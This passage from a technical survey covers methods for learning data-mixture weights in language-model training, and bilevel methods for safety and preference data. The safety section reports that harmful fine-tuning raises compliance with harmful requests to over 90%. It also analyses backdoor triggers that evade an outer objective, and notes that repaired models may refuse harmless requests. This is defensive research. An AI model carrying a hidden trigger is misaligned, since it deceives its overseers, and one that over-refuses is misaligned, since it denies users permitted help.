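Reuse needed 74% fewer runs than the full search and kept 95% of its gain. Training on the best reused mixture also matched the final score from training on the natural proportions in about a third as many steps.

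Reuse works best when the new data does not change which of the old domains are useful. Adding code breaks this condition because a model learns some of the same skills from code as from web pages about software development. The last row of the table comes from a version that recalculated the share of software development pages when code was added.

The saving is largest for small models. Judging from parameter and token counts, the 832 proxy runs take about 75% as much computation as one billion-parameter test run. They would take about 0.2% as much as training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. At that scale, the main benefit of reuse is probably faster development.

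### Comparison with equal proportions

Chen and colleagues compared several methods, including DoReMi, DoGE, Data Mixing Laws and Skill-It, with stratified sampling, which gives every domain the same share. Skill-It first trains a model on each domain alone to see how training on that domain affects the others. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of two, three or seven domains and measured average test perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The models trained on equal shares scored between 17 and 47.

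| Method | Extra runs | Combinations where it beat equal shares | Worst change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best of 10 mixtures | 10 | 4 of 6 | 0.49 worse |
| Data Mixing Laws | 10 | 4 of 6 | 1.64 worse |
| Skill-It | One per domain | 5 of 6 | 0.55 worse |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | 6.90 worse |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.84 worse |
| AIOLI | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.20 better |

None of the earlier methods won every time. Chen and colleagues explain this by writing the methods in a common form. Each one assumes a rule for how the mixture affects the loss. For methods that adjust weights during training, the rule is

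$$\ell_i^{\,t+1} = \ell_i^{\,t} - \sum_j A_{ij}^t\,w_j^t,$$

where $A_{ij}^t$ is how much training on domain $j$ lowers the loss on domain $i$ at that stage. This form fits real training runs well, explaining about 95% of the variation in the loss. The problem is that the methods use poor values for $A$. DoReMi, for instance, assumes that training on a domain helps only that domain. Across methods and datasets, those with values closer to the measured ones tended to improve more on equal shares.

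AIOLI, their own method, measures $A$ during the main training run. In each round, it trains briefly on mixtures dominated by one domain at a time and records how the loss on every domain changes. It then raises the weights of the domains that lowered the total loss most. This requires many evaluations but no extra training runs. AIOLI beat equal shares on all six combinations, by an average of only 0.27 points of perplexity, or about 1%.

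The test puts some of the other methods at a disadvantage. The objective was the average loss over the training domains themselves, which suits equal shares well. Equal shares would be a weaker baseline if the developer wanted something else, as in the two-source example. DoReMi was designed for a different objective. In a separate comparison in *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a billion-parameter model trained with DoReMi's proportions averaged 47.1% on 13 tasks, compared with 44.8% for hand-set proportions.

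With ten runs, Data Mixing Laws beat equal shares on all three pairs of domains and on one of the two sets of three, but not on the set of seven. It may have had too few runs, since the later rule from *Olmix*, $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ domains, gives nine runs for two domains, 12 for three and 24 for seven. Equal shares are still an essential baseline, because they take no compute to choose and several more complicated methods have done worse.

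### Reducing the cost of the search

FastMix trains one proxy instead of many, alternating ordinary training steps with gradient descent updates to the domain weights. Each update uses one-step gradient alignment, as in DoGE. FastMix also adds two terms to the outer objective to reduce overfitting. One favours even weights, and the other is a small multiple of the training loss. The second term pulls the weights slightly towards data that is easy to fit. In the two-source example, a multiple of 0.1 moves the best weight on B from 0.40 to 0.39.

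They compared methods on 17 domains from the Pile, using the loss on web text as the outer objective and a billion-parameter model for the final test:

| Method | Proxies | GPU-hours of search | Average accuracy on 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 512 | 720.5 | 47.2% |
| CLIMB | 64 | 71.9 | 47.5% |
| FastMix | 1 | 1.3 | 48.2% |

The saving is large, but Tan and colleagues are cautious about using the method outside academic datasets. On industrial data, they found that proxies with fewer than 500 million parameters gave noisy proportions with both FastMix and RegMix. The reward for even weights did little to stop the mixture from collapsing onto a few sources. A strict limit on repetition, such as three times a source's original size, worked better. *Olmix* also supports repetition limits, but it found that proxies with 15 million parameters are enough, which conflicts with the warning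 about small proxies.

Tan and colleagues also noticed that some sources mattered most early in training and others only later, so no fixed mixture could suit the whole run. RegMix-D addresses this by changing the mixture during training. Each of RegMix's proxy runs produces a loss curve, but RegMix uses only the last point. Zhao and colleagues instead train a predictor to estimate the loss at the next checkpoint from the current step, mixture and loss. At five points during training, RegMix-D switches to the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

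The developer can plan the whole schedule in advance by feeding each predicted loss into the next prediction. Alternatively, the predictor can use the large model's actual loss at each switch, scaled to match the losses of the small proxies. With 512 proxies, the second version averaged 48.4% on 13 tasks, compared with 47.4% for RegMix. With only 128 proxies, it reached 48.2%. All 26 settings that Zhao and colleagues tried beat RegMix, so the improvement probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice of settings. The method is still greedy because it optimizes only for the next segment at each switch, but a segment covers about a sixth of the run, far more than FastMix's single step.

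DeMix makes proxy models without training a new one for each mixture. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, start from one base model and train a separate copy for each of seven datasets. They then take a weighted average of the copies' parameters to imitate training on a mixture. Testing each proxy takes as much computation as training on 13 million tokens, so they can try hundreds of mixtures.

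In the two-source example, the copies are $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 10$. Averaging them with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ gives $10\,w_B$, the same model that training on the mixture would produce. The two match because both losses have the same curvature. If B's loss curved four times as steeply, training on equal shares would give $\theta = 8$, but the average would still be 5. For large models, the approximation is best when the copies stay close to the base model. Li and colleagues include 50% general text in each copy's training data, which raised the rank correlation with real training runs from 0.65 to 0.79.

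The table shows how well different proxies ranked 96 mixtures, compared with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens of each.

| Proxies | Total training tokens | Rank correlation, all mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112, each trained on 2 billion tokens | 224 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112, each trained on 12 billion tokens | 1,344 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
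| 112 averages of seven copies | 211 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Averaging was as accurate as the longer proxy runs and used about a sixth of the compute. However, even the best proxies were much worse at ranking the top mixtures than at separating good mixtures from bad, and the final choice is among the top mixtures.

When Li and colleagues trained full models, the mixtures from DeMix also did better than those from RegMix and CLIMB. Raising the number of averaged proxies from 224 to 448 made the result worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting noise. But the mixture from 448 proxies was the best of the DeMix mixtures when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model, so the drop may be due to chance.

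### Transfer from small to large models

Most of these methods assume that a good mixture for a small model is also good for a large one. *Olmix* supports this up to a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between proxies with 1 million and 120 million parameters. The poor correlation for short proxy runs in the DeMix experiments seems to contradict this, but those runs were judged on benchmark scores. A small or briefly trained model may fail nearly every mathematics problem whatever its mixture, while its loss on the correct answers still improves smoothly. Loss is therefore probably the better measure for small proxies.

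At larger sizes, the best mixture does appear to change. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, start from the idea that a model divides a limited capacity among the skills it is learning. They trained models of three sizes on mathematics and general knowledge. For mathematics, going from the small to the large model reduced the loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. For knowledge, the ratio was 4.3, so extra capacity does not benefit every domain in the same proportion. Their formula for the validation loss includes both the mixture $w$ and the model size $M$:

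$$F(w, M) = C + \sum_s \frac{K_s}{(t_s \cdot w)^{\alpha_s}\,M^{\beta_s}}.$$

The sum runs over hidden skills, such as factual recall, and $t_s \cdot w$ is the share of the mixture that teaches skill $s$. The other symbols are constants fitted to small training runs. The best mixture depends on model size $M$ when the exponents $\beta_s$ differ between skills. If they were all equal, a larger model would shrink every term by the same factor, and one mixture would be best at every size. Under the fitted formula, the best mixture for larger models has more general-knowledge data and less mathematics and code.

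They tested the formula on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest model used to fit the formula had 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active. The final test used a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The table gives weighted average benchmark scores for data mixtures designed for four aims. SODM is an earlier formula that also includes model size.

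| Aim | Mixture copied from small models | Data Mixing Laws | SODM | Capacity-aware formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.4% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| Mathematics | 44.8% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 49.7% |
| Code | 49.7% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 52.8% |
| Knowledge | 55.1% | 55.0% | 55.9% | 56.5% |

Copying a mixture from small models did worst in three of the four rows and lost almost five points on mathematics. The new formula did best in all four rows, but SODM achieved more than half of the formula's improvement over copying. The formula's lead over SODM may come partly from the choice of proxy runs. Its runs were concentrated at the smallest and largest sizes, which reduced the prediction error, while the other methods spread their runs evenly.

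A developer can also automate the choice of when to test mixtures on small models and when to use larger ones. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the score of each untested mixture and the uncertainty of that prediction. Its multi-fidelity version makes these predictions for several model sizes at once, then repeatedly chooses the mixture and size expected to give the most information about the best large-model score per unit of compute. In the main experiment, the search tested mixtures almost entirely on small models at first, then on a range of sizes, and finally mostly on large models. It found its best mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model more than five times as fast as RegMix.

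That experiment concerned fine-tuning, not pretraining, and its plotted scores differ by only about half a percentage point. A related analysis is more informative about transfer. Mostly the same datasets mattered for the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, but the 500-million-parameter model depended on many more. A developer who cannot run a full search at several sizes could at least repeat it with a second, larger proxy. If the two searches produce clearly different mixtures, neither is safe to copy directly to a much larger model.

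## Weighting safety and preference data

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken that training even when the new data is harmless. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned several models and measured the share of harmful requests the models answered. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after training on school mathematics problems. Adding 100 harmful examples to the same training set raised it to 93.6%.

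Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data need a way to limit this damage, and there is often too much data to check by hand. A bilevel method puts the customer's data in the inner loop and a trusted set of safe examples in the outer loop. Preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers, has a similar problem because many of the choices are careless or uninformed. In this case, the trusted set can consist of experts' choices.

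### Filtering fine-tuning data with SEAL

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learned a weight for each fine-tuning example, starting from a model that already had safety training. They used the weights only to rank the examples, then fine-tuned on the top-ranked ones, giving each of them equal weight.

Shen and colleagues used the penalty method, multiplying the loss on the safe set by $1-\gamma$ and the penalty by $\gamma$, which corresponds to $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. To save computation, they ran their experiments with a lighter version that drops the copy of the model trained only on the fine-tuning data. They reasoned that a large model can fit every fine-tuning example almost perfectly, so the smallest possible training loss is close to zero whatever the data weights are.

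With only one copy, the ranking no longer measures whether learning from the safe set makes an example easier to predict. An example gains weight whenever its loss is below the weighted average, so a harmless but unusual answer can rank below a harmful but predictable one.

The two-source example shows how badly this can fail when no model fits all the data. When the single copy starts from equal weights, its $\theta$ is always below 5, so source A has the lower loss and gains weight. This moves $\theta$ closer to 0. Eventually A gets all the weight, but the two-copy version finds the right weights.

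The penalty was also very small. For Llama-3-8B, $\gamma$ started at zero and rose by 0.03 per epoch for three epochs, so the safe data always had more than 90% of the weight in the objective. In effect, SEAL ranked the fine-tuning examples mainly by how well a model trained on the safe set could predict them.

### What counted as safe

In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on RedOrca. It combines 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, a collection of general instructions and answers, with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. The safe set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. Because it was as large as the training set, overfitting to it is less of a concern than in most work on learning data weights.

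However, SlimOrca is a dataset for teaching models to follow ordinary instructions, and all the harmless training data comes from it. A selector could therefore do well on this task by recognising SlimOrca's style without distinguishing safe from unsafe content. Shen and colleagues print three examples from the bottom of the Llama-3 ranking, which are consistent with this. One is a question about training a dog to attack people. The other two are harmless: an answer about an English village that calls the user "sweetie", and a sentence saying that a university association is based in Brussels.

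SEAL kept 80% of the data, which is almost exactly the share of RedOrca that is harmless. A company with real customer data would not know in advance what share of it is harmless.

### How much SEAL helped

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all of RedOrca, so a score of 50% means no improvement over that model. Two of the three tests, HEx-PHI and Anthropic's HH dataset, concern safety. HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and HH has conversations that test whether a model is helpful and harmless. The third test measures usefulness on new SlimOrca instructions.

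The comparison included DSIR, which here selects text that resembles the safe set, and SafeInstr, which mixes safe answers to harmful instructions into the training data, at about 2% to 3% of the total. Each cell gives the win rate for Llama-3-8B, followed by the win rate for Merlinite-7B.

| Training data | HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 / 60.0 | 56.3 / 50.0 | 50.8 / 55.0 |
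| DSIR | 57.6 / 62.3 | 54.0 / 56.4 | 55.8 / 53.0 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 / 64.4 | 64.5 / 62.9 | 54.2 / 53.6 |
| SEAL | 60.2 / 76.7 | 69.3 / 61.5 | 53.9 / 55.8 |
| SEAL and SafeInstr | 67.2 / 76.4 | 77.3 / 64.9 | 53.9 / 53.8 |

SEAL beat random selection in all six comparisons. The two safety tests do not come from SlimOrca, so SEAL's gains on them reflect more than a better fit to the safe set's source. SafeInstr did about as well as SEAL on HEx-PHI for Merlinite and needs no outer loop. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that training directly on trusted data is hard to beat, although here combining SafeInstr with SEAL worked best on HEx-PHI.

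A win rate does not measure how often a model complied with harmful requests. In an example from Shen and colleagues, both models decline to explain how to hack a company's database, but the losing answer then mentions that online tutorials can teach this. A model could win many such comparisons by leaving hints like this out of its refusals, even if it refused no more often.

A bigger doubt comes from another experiment, in which Shen and colleagues trained selectors with two smaller models, Phi-3 and Pythia-2.8B, and used them to choose data for Merlinite. The gains below are in percentage points over training on all the data, with the two safety tests averaged. The hours include training the selector.

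| Data kept | Selection | Safety gain | Usefulness gain | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | SEAL with Phi-3 | 19.1 | 5.8 | 33 |
| 80% | SEAL with Pythia | 15.7 | 4.8 | 27 |
| 80% | Random | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 20% | SEAL with Phi-3 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 23 |
| 20% | SEAL with Pythia | 14.5 | 4.7 | 17 |
| 20% | Random | 15.2 | 2.9 | 3 |

With 80% of the data kept, the selectors clearly helped, even though Merlinite is larger than the models used to train them. With 20% kept, random selection was just as safe, probably because less fine-tuning does less damage. A developer who can discard most of the data can therefore get most of the safety gain in three hours without learning any weights. SEAL is more useful when the developer needs to keep most of the data.

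SEAL's results were also weaker in two other settings. When Pythia-2.8B was fine-tuned, SEAL scored 54.5% on HEx-PHI and random selection scored 55.5%. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on data with no unsafe examples, SEAL scored 52.6% and random selection scored 53.5%. A win rate on 330 prompts has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so both differences could be noise. The evidence for SEAL comes mainly from larger models and from data with a substantial share of unsafe examples.

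### Repairing a model with one example

Zhang and colleagues let the harmful fine-tuning happen and then repair the model with a little more training. Their outer loop chooses which examples of refusal to use. Let $\theta_0$ be the original safe model, $\theta^*$ the model after the customer's fine-tuning, and $\theta(w)$ the model after the repair. Leaving aside a regularisation term, the outer objective is

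$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}\, D\big(\theta_0, \theta(w); x\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}\, D\big(\theta^*, \theta(w); x\big).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to answers to prompt $x$. The repaired model should respond to harmful prompts as the original model does and perform the customer's task as the fine-tuned model does. "Safe" therefore means behaving as the original model did, including any mistakes it made.

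The candidate pool came from 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The outer loop chose one example, a request for help bypassing system security checks followed by a short refusal. Zhang and colleagues then trained each damaged model on this example for ten epochs. The table gives the share of harmful HEx-PHI and AdvBench requests that succeeded before and after the repair.

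| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Mathematics and 100 harmful examples | 93.6% → 0.0% | 97.0% → 17.3% | 96.4% → 10.0% |
| Backdoor data, tested with the trigger | 92.7% → 0.0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |

The repair reduced mathematics accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. It also worked when the harmful data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it took about one minute of GPU time. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the repair of GPT-4.1 used ten, and it lowered the share from 12.4% to zero.

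The outer loop accounts for little of the improvement, because almost any refusal worked. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful fine-tuning had raised the success rate to 95.2%. One example from a single category, such as malware or fraud, lowered it to between 0.6% and 16.4%. Three general refusals lowered it to 0.3% or less, and one of these was a refusal to explain how to cause damage, which a developer could write by hand.

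Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the gradients helps explain this. In each of four models, the 20 largest components of the gradient from one refusal accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size. The overlap between these main directions and those of the average gradient over the whole pool was 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Different refusals push the model in nearly the same direction, so it matters little which one the outer loop picks.

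### Behaviour that the outer objective misses

The last row of the table reports the only test of deliberately hidden behaviour in these safety studies. A backdoored model is meant to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Ordinary safety tests and an outer loop can both miss this behaviour.

The two-source example illustrates the problem if the model has a second parameter, $\phi$, that affects only its response to the trigger, and source A is divided into a clean half and a backdoored half. Both halves still pull $\theta$ towards 0, but the backdoored half also pulls $\phi$ towards 1, while all the other data pulls $\phi$ towards 0. If each source's loss on $\phi$ has the same form as its loss on $\theta$, training sets $\phi$ to the backdoored half's weight. The validation loss depends only on $\theta$, so it is zero whenever B has a weight of 0.4. The remaining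 0.6 could all be on the clean half, giving $\phi = 0$, or all on the backdoored half, giving $\phi = 0.6$. The two halves have identical hypergradients, so the outer loop does not favour either.

The repair removed the backdoor even though its training prompt did not contain the trigger, which is encouraging. But the researchers knew the trigger and could test for it. Their result does not show that the repair would remove a more elaborate hidden behaviour, or one unrelated to refusing requests.

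The models may also have become too cautious. The repaired Mistral answered fewer harmful requests than the original, although the objective was to match the original. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues added the main refusal directions directly to a model's parameters, and the model refused harmless requests when the correction was too strong. The main tests of usefulness may not detect this problem, because they cover tasks such as mathematics, database queries and summarising conversations, which include few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

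Zhang and colleagues' tests support the conclusion that one example can restore refusals of direct harmful requests. This is narrower than their claim of a full recovery of safety alignment. The test requests did not overlap with the 256 instructions in the pool, but they covered the same kinds of harm.

### Rewriting unsafe answers

Filtering removes a harmful question along with its bad answer, so the model never learns a good answer to that question. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, keep some of these questions and have the model write new answers as it trains. The outer loop weights the questions with the same one-copy update as the lighter version of SEAL. If the model writes several answers to a question, each answer's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it.

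They prove that selecting data in this way gives a lower validation loss than mixing the trusted and untrusted data, when the untrusted data makes up enough of the mixture. The proof assumes that one model can fit all the untrusted examples perfectly, but under that assumption many different weights are optimal. Many models fit a single useful example perfectly, and the bilevel problem allows the outer loop to choose the one with the lowest validation loss. The optimal weights could therefore all go to that example, and a new model trained on it alone would learn very little. The theorem guarantees a good model, but not weights that would be useful for training another one.

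The safety experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on RedOrca and used safe SlimOrca examples in the outer loop. Every 500 steps, the model rewrote its answers, generating one per question.

| Method | Loss on safe validation data | Loss on selected RedOrca data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing safe data and RedOrca equally | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| Random selection | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Bilevel selection without rewriting | 0.85 | 1.25 |
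| Rewriting a fixed 10% of answers | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Rewriting the lowest-ranked 10% | 0.82 | 1.02 |

The results average four runs, and the standard deviations are at most about 0.01. Using the learned weights to choose which answers to rewrite made a large difference to the last column. The same method also had the lowest losses when Xiao and colleagues used Anthropic's preference data in the outer loop.

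The last column is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. A low loss is unsurprising if the column includes rewritten answers, because a model predicts its own writing well, but it is a bad sign if the column covers the original unsafe answers. The first column is clearer, but it measures how well the model fits more data of the kind used in the outer loop.

The other results in the safety experiment cover general question answering, where rewriting also helped, but not how the models respond to harmful requests. Rewriting is a sensible way to keep difficult questions in the training set, but the experiment does not show that it makes a model safer.

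### Preferred and rejected answers

The test in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* uses only two data weights, one for preferred answers and one for rejected answers from Anthropic's HH data. The validation set contains only preferred answers, so the test is a useful check of an optimiser, but a developer could set these weights without learning them.

The experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B by training a small set of added parameters. The paper's method, LeGo-BiO, reached a training loss similar to that of three methods that had full access to the inner objective, and was much faster than two of them.

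The experiment measures losses but includes no safety benchmark. A lower loss means the model imitates preferred answers better, but a preferred answer is only the better of two and may still be unsafe. LeGo-BiO also needs the parameters of each fine-tuned model, so it would not work with a service that returns only the model's answers.

### Reward models and expert judgement

Reward models affect safety less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, so errors in the preference data used to train the reward model can change the language model's behavior. Driss and colleagues weighted 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two chatbots.

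All seven authors are affiliated with Arena or another company, Hiddenweights. Arena also supplied the preferences and the list of suspected bots for one experiment. The companies may benefit from the method's success, so independent replication would be valuable.

If $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer, the usual training loss for a pair of answers, the Bradley–Terry loss, is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})}}.$$

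A model that scores every answer equally has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the same as guessing.

The main outer objective was the loss on the STEM preferences. Some of these came from annotators with a relevant degree or experience in software engineering, and others from pairs of mathematical solutions in which only one was correct. The test loss was 0.663 with equal weights, barely better than guessing, and 0.557 with learned weights. This corresponds to an increase from about 52% to 57% in the geometric mean probability given to the preferred answer. The reward model improved substantially but still ranked technical answers poorly.

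The test pairs came from the same two collections as the validation pairs. The result therefore shows that weighting can adapt general preferences to a particular kind of expert judgement, but not that the model became better at judging other subjects.

### When selection teaches a shortcut

Driss and colleagues also compared learned weights with methods that score each preference once and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, while the best of these methods, TRAK, gave 0.619 when it kept 90% of the data.

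When only 10% of the pairs were kept, the loss was 1.02 with TRAK and above 1.7 with TracIn and another influence method, all much worse than guessing. Answer length probably explains TracIn's result. The preferred answer was the shorter one in 40% of all pairs, but in 81% of the pairs that TracIn kept. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to prefer short answers regardless of quality, and it would then be confidently wrong about many of the test pairs.

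Driss and colleagues point out that they have not proved this explanation. TRAK also did badly, even though its selected pairs had nearly the usual proportion of shorter preferred answers, so length cannot be the whole cause. Still, a developer could spot a possible problem before training with a simple check of what the selected data has in common.

### Suspected bots and synthetic labels

In another experiment, Driss and colleagues mixed 10,000 preferences from suspected bots and other hostile users with 10,000 to 100,000 human preferences. The outer objective was the loss on the difficult specialist prompts. As the outer loop ran, the weights of the bot data fell relative to those of the human data. The outer loop had no access to Arena's bot labels, so this is good evidence that a trusted set can help identify bad data.

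With equal weights, the bot data could harm the reward model, especially when human data was scarce. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases. But with 60,000 or more human preferences, the weights noticeably overfitted the validation set.

Driss and colleagues then tested labels from a language model. Gemini 3 Flash chose between the same pairs of answers and agreed with the human choice 68% of the time. They compared 45,000 human labels, 110,000 synthetic ones and a combination of both, again using the difficult prompts as the outer objective:

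- With equal weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, and adding synthetic labels did not improve on them.
- With learned weights, the synthetic labels alone did almost as well as the human ones, and the combination did best.

This is a practical benefit, since synthetic labels cost much less to collect. However, the difficult prompts also came from Arena, and human votes decided which answers were right. The experiment therefore measures agreement with Arena's users, who may share some mistakes with the general voters whose votes are in the training set.

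One validation set covers STEM and the other covers difficult prompts. Neither focuses on safety, so the outer loop could reduce the influence of votes about harmful requests without affecting either validation score. The reported tests cover only the reward models, and it is unknown whether a language model trained with them would behave better.

### Transfer to larger reward models

Driss and colleagues also tested whether data weights learned with their 500-million-parameter model would work for larger ones. They learned the weights on 45,000 Arena preferences and 5,000 STEM preferences, then used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

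The learned weights beat equal weights at all three sizes, both with one weight per example and with the linear map from embeddings. The larger models needed only one ordinary pass over the weighted data, without hypergradients. All the models were from the Qwen2.5 family, so the experiment does not test transfer between families.

### Ranking as the outer objective

The outer objective can be a measure that would not work as a training loss. For example, Driss and colleagues used the outer loop to bring a reward model's ranking of chatbots closer to the ranking from human votes. Arena records which chatbot wrote each answer, so the reward model's ranking can be computed by averaging its scores for each chatbot.

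Ranks change in jumps, so they have no useful derivative. Driss and colleagues replaced them with soft ranks. If chatbot $i$ has an average score of $s_i$, its soft rank is

$$\tilde r_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - s_i)/\tau}}.$$

A chatbot's soft rank increases by almost 1 for each other chatbot with a much higher score, and by almost 0 for each with a much lower score. With scores of 3, 1 and 0 and $\tau = 1$, the soft ranks are about 1.17, 2.15 and 2.68. A smaller $\tau$ brings them closer to 1, 2 and 3. The outer loop maximises the correlation between the soft ranks from the reward model and those from human votes.

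The table shows results for chatbots held out from training.

| Training loss | Outer objective | Rank correlation | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | None | 0.541 | 7.91 |
| Preferences | Preferences | 0.565 | 7.67 |
| Ranking | None | 0.325 | 9.05 |
| Preferences | Ranking | 0.625 | 7.31 |

Using the ranking to choose the weights gave the best result, and training directly on it gave the worst. Having two levels is an advantage here because the model learns about individual answers from the preference loss, so the outer loop only has to adjust how much each preference is emphasised.

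Driss and colleagues repeated the test on nine other splits, each holding out a different set of chatbots. The median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights learned from preferences and 0.95 with weights learned from the ranking. The correlation depends on which chatbots are in the test, but the order of the three methods stayed the same. A linear map learned from 50,000 pairs raised the correlation on a set of 92,000 pairs from 0.648 to 0.915, close to the 0.925 from learning a separate weight for every pair.

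Because the tests hold out whole chatbots, the reward model cannot succeed just by recognising the ones it trained on. It could still reward a style that popular chatbots share, such as careful formatting, since that would also rank the chatbots correctly by average score. The tests measure only this ranking, so a developer training a chatbot with such a model should also check how well it scores individual answers.

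## Checking for overfitting to the validation set

Learned weights can lower the validation loss by suiting the kind of data in the validation set, which also helps on new data. Validation overfitting occurs when they lower it by suiting the particular examples in the set, because that improvement doesn't carry over to new data. It is usually measured by the gap between the validation loss and the loss on a test set of fresh data from the same source. The expected gap is zero for a model chosen without the validation set.

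A gap between the validation and test losses is not always harmful, because the test loss may still be falling, only more slowly. Further outer updates do harm once the test loss starts to rise.

### The gap in the two-source example

As in the earlier comparison of ways to use trusted data, suppose the developer has only a sample of points around 4, here $m$ validation points with a standard deviation of 4. The loss on a point $x$ is $(\theta - x)^2/2$, so the outer loop moves $\theta$ to the sample average. The expected target loss is half the variance of that average, or $16/(2m)$. With 16 points it is 0.5, which is no better than with equal weights. With 1,600 points it is 0.005.

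The table gives the expected losses on individual points. The scatter adds 8 to the target loss, whatever the model.

| Weights | Validation points | Validation loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any number | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Learned | 16 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Learned | 160 | 7.95 | 8.05 | 0.1 |
| Learned | 1,600 | 7.995 | 8.005 | 0.01 |

With 16 points, learning the weights lowers the validation loss by 1 and leaves the test loss unchanged on average. A developer without a test set would see only the lower validation loss.

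Learning extra weights makes overfitting to the validation set worse. Suppose the model had 100 parameters, each with its own pair of sources, and equal weights were already right for 99 of them. Learning all 100 weights would add $8/m$ of expected loss per parameter, so it would take 1,600 validation points to match equal weights, compared with 16 if we learned only the weight that needs to change.

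### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers can overfit a validation set without computing hypergradients. Suppose they train 512 models on different mixtures and keep the one with the best score on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Near 50% accuracy, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If all the mixtures were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would overstate that model's true accuracy by about 5 points on average, compared with 2.4 points for 10 mixtures.

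In practice the errors are correlated, because all the models answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score and gives no mixture an advantage. Chance differences between scores come only from the questions on which the models' results differ. If the correlation between any two models' results on a question were 0.75, the exaggeration would fall by half, to about 2.4 points.

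Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, prove a general limit for this kind of search. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected gap after comparing $N$ candidates on $m$ validation examples is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2m}}.$$

For 512 candidates and 1,000 questions, the bound is 5.6 points, regardless of how closely the models agree. Doubling the number of candidates raises the bound only to 5.9 points. Halving the bound requires four times as many questions.

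### How stability limits the gap

An outer loop that follows hypergradients can fit the validation set much more closely than a search over a fixed list. Bao and colleagues use uniform stability to bound the resulting gap between validation loss and loss on fresh examples. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable on validation if replacing any one validation example changes the final model's expected loss on any example by at most $\varepsilon$. They prove that the expected gap is then at most $\varepsilon$. This is because a validation example differs from a fresh one only in that the outer loop has used it, so if swapping the two would hardly change the model, the model cannot do much better on the one it used.

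In the two-source example, replacing a validation point at 4 with one at 8 moves the trained $\theta$ by $4/m$, which is 0.25 with 16 validation points and 0.0025 with 1,600.

For unrolled training, let $T_{\text{out}}$ be the number of outer updates and $T_{\text{in}}$ the number of training steps before each one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound grows with the two counts as

$$\frac{T_{\text{out}}^{\,\kappa}}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(1+\eta\beta)^{2T_{\text{in}}}}{m},$$

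where each expression holds the other count fixed. Here $\eta$ is the training step size, $\beta$ is the smoothness constant of the training loss, and $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. Longer inner runs push $\kappa$ towards 1, so the bound then grows almost in proportion to the number of outer updates.

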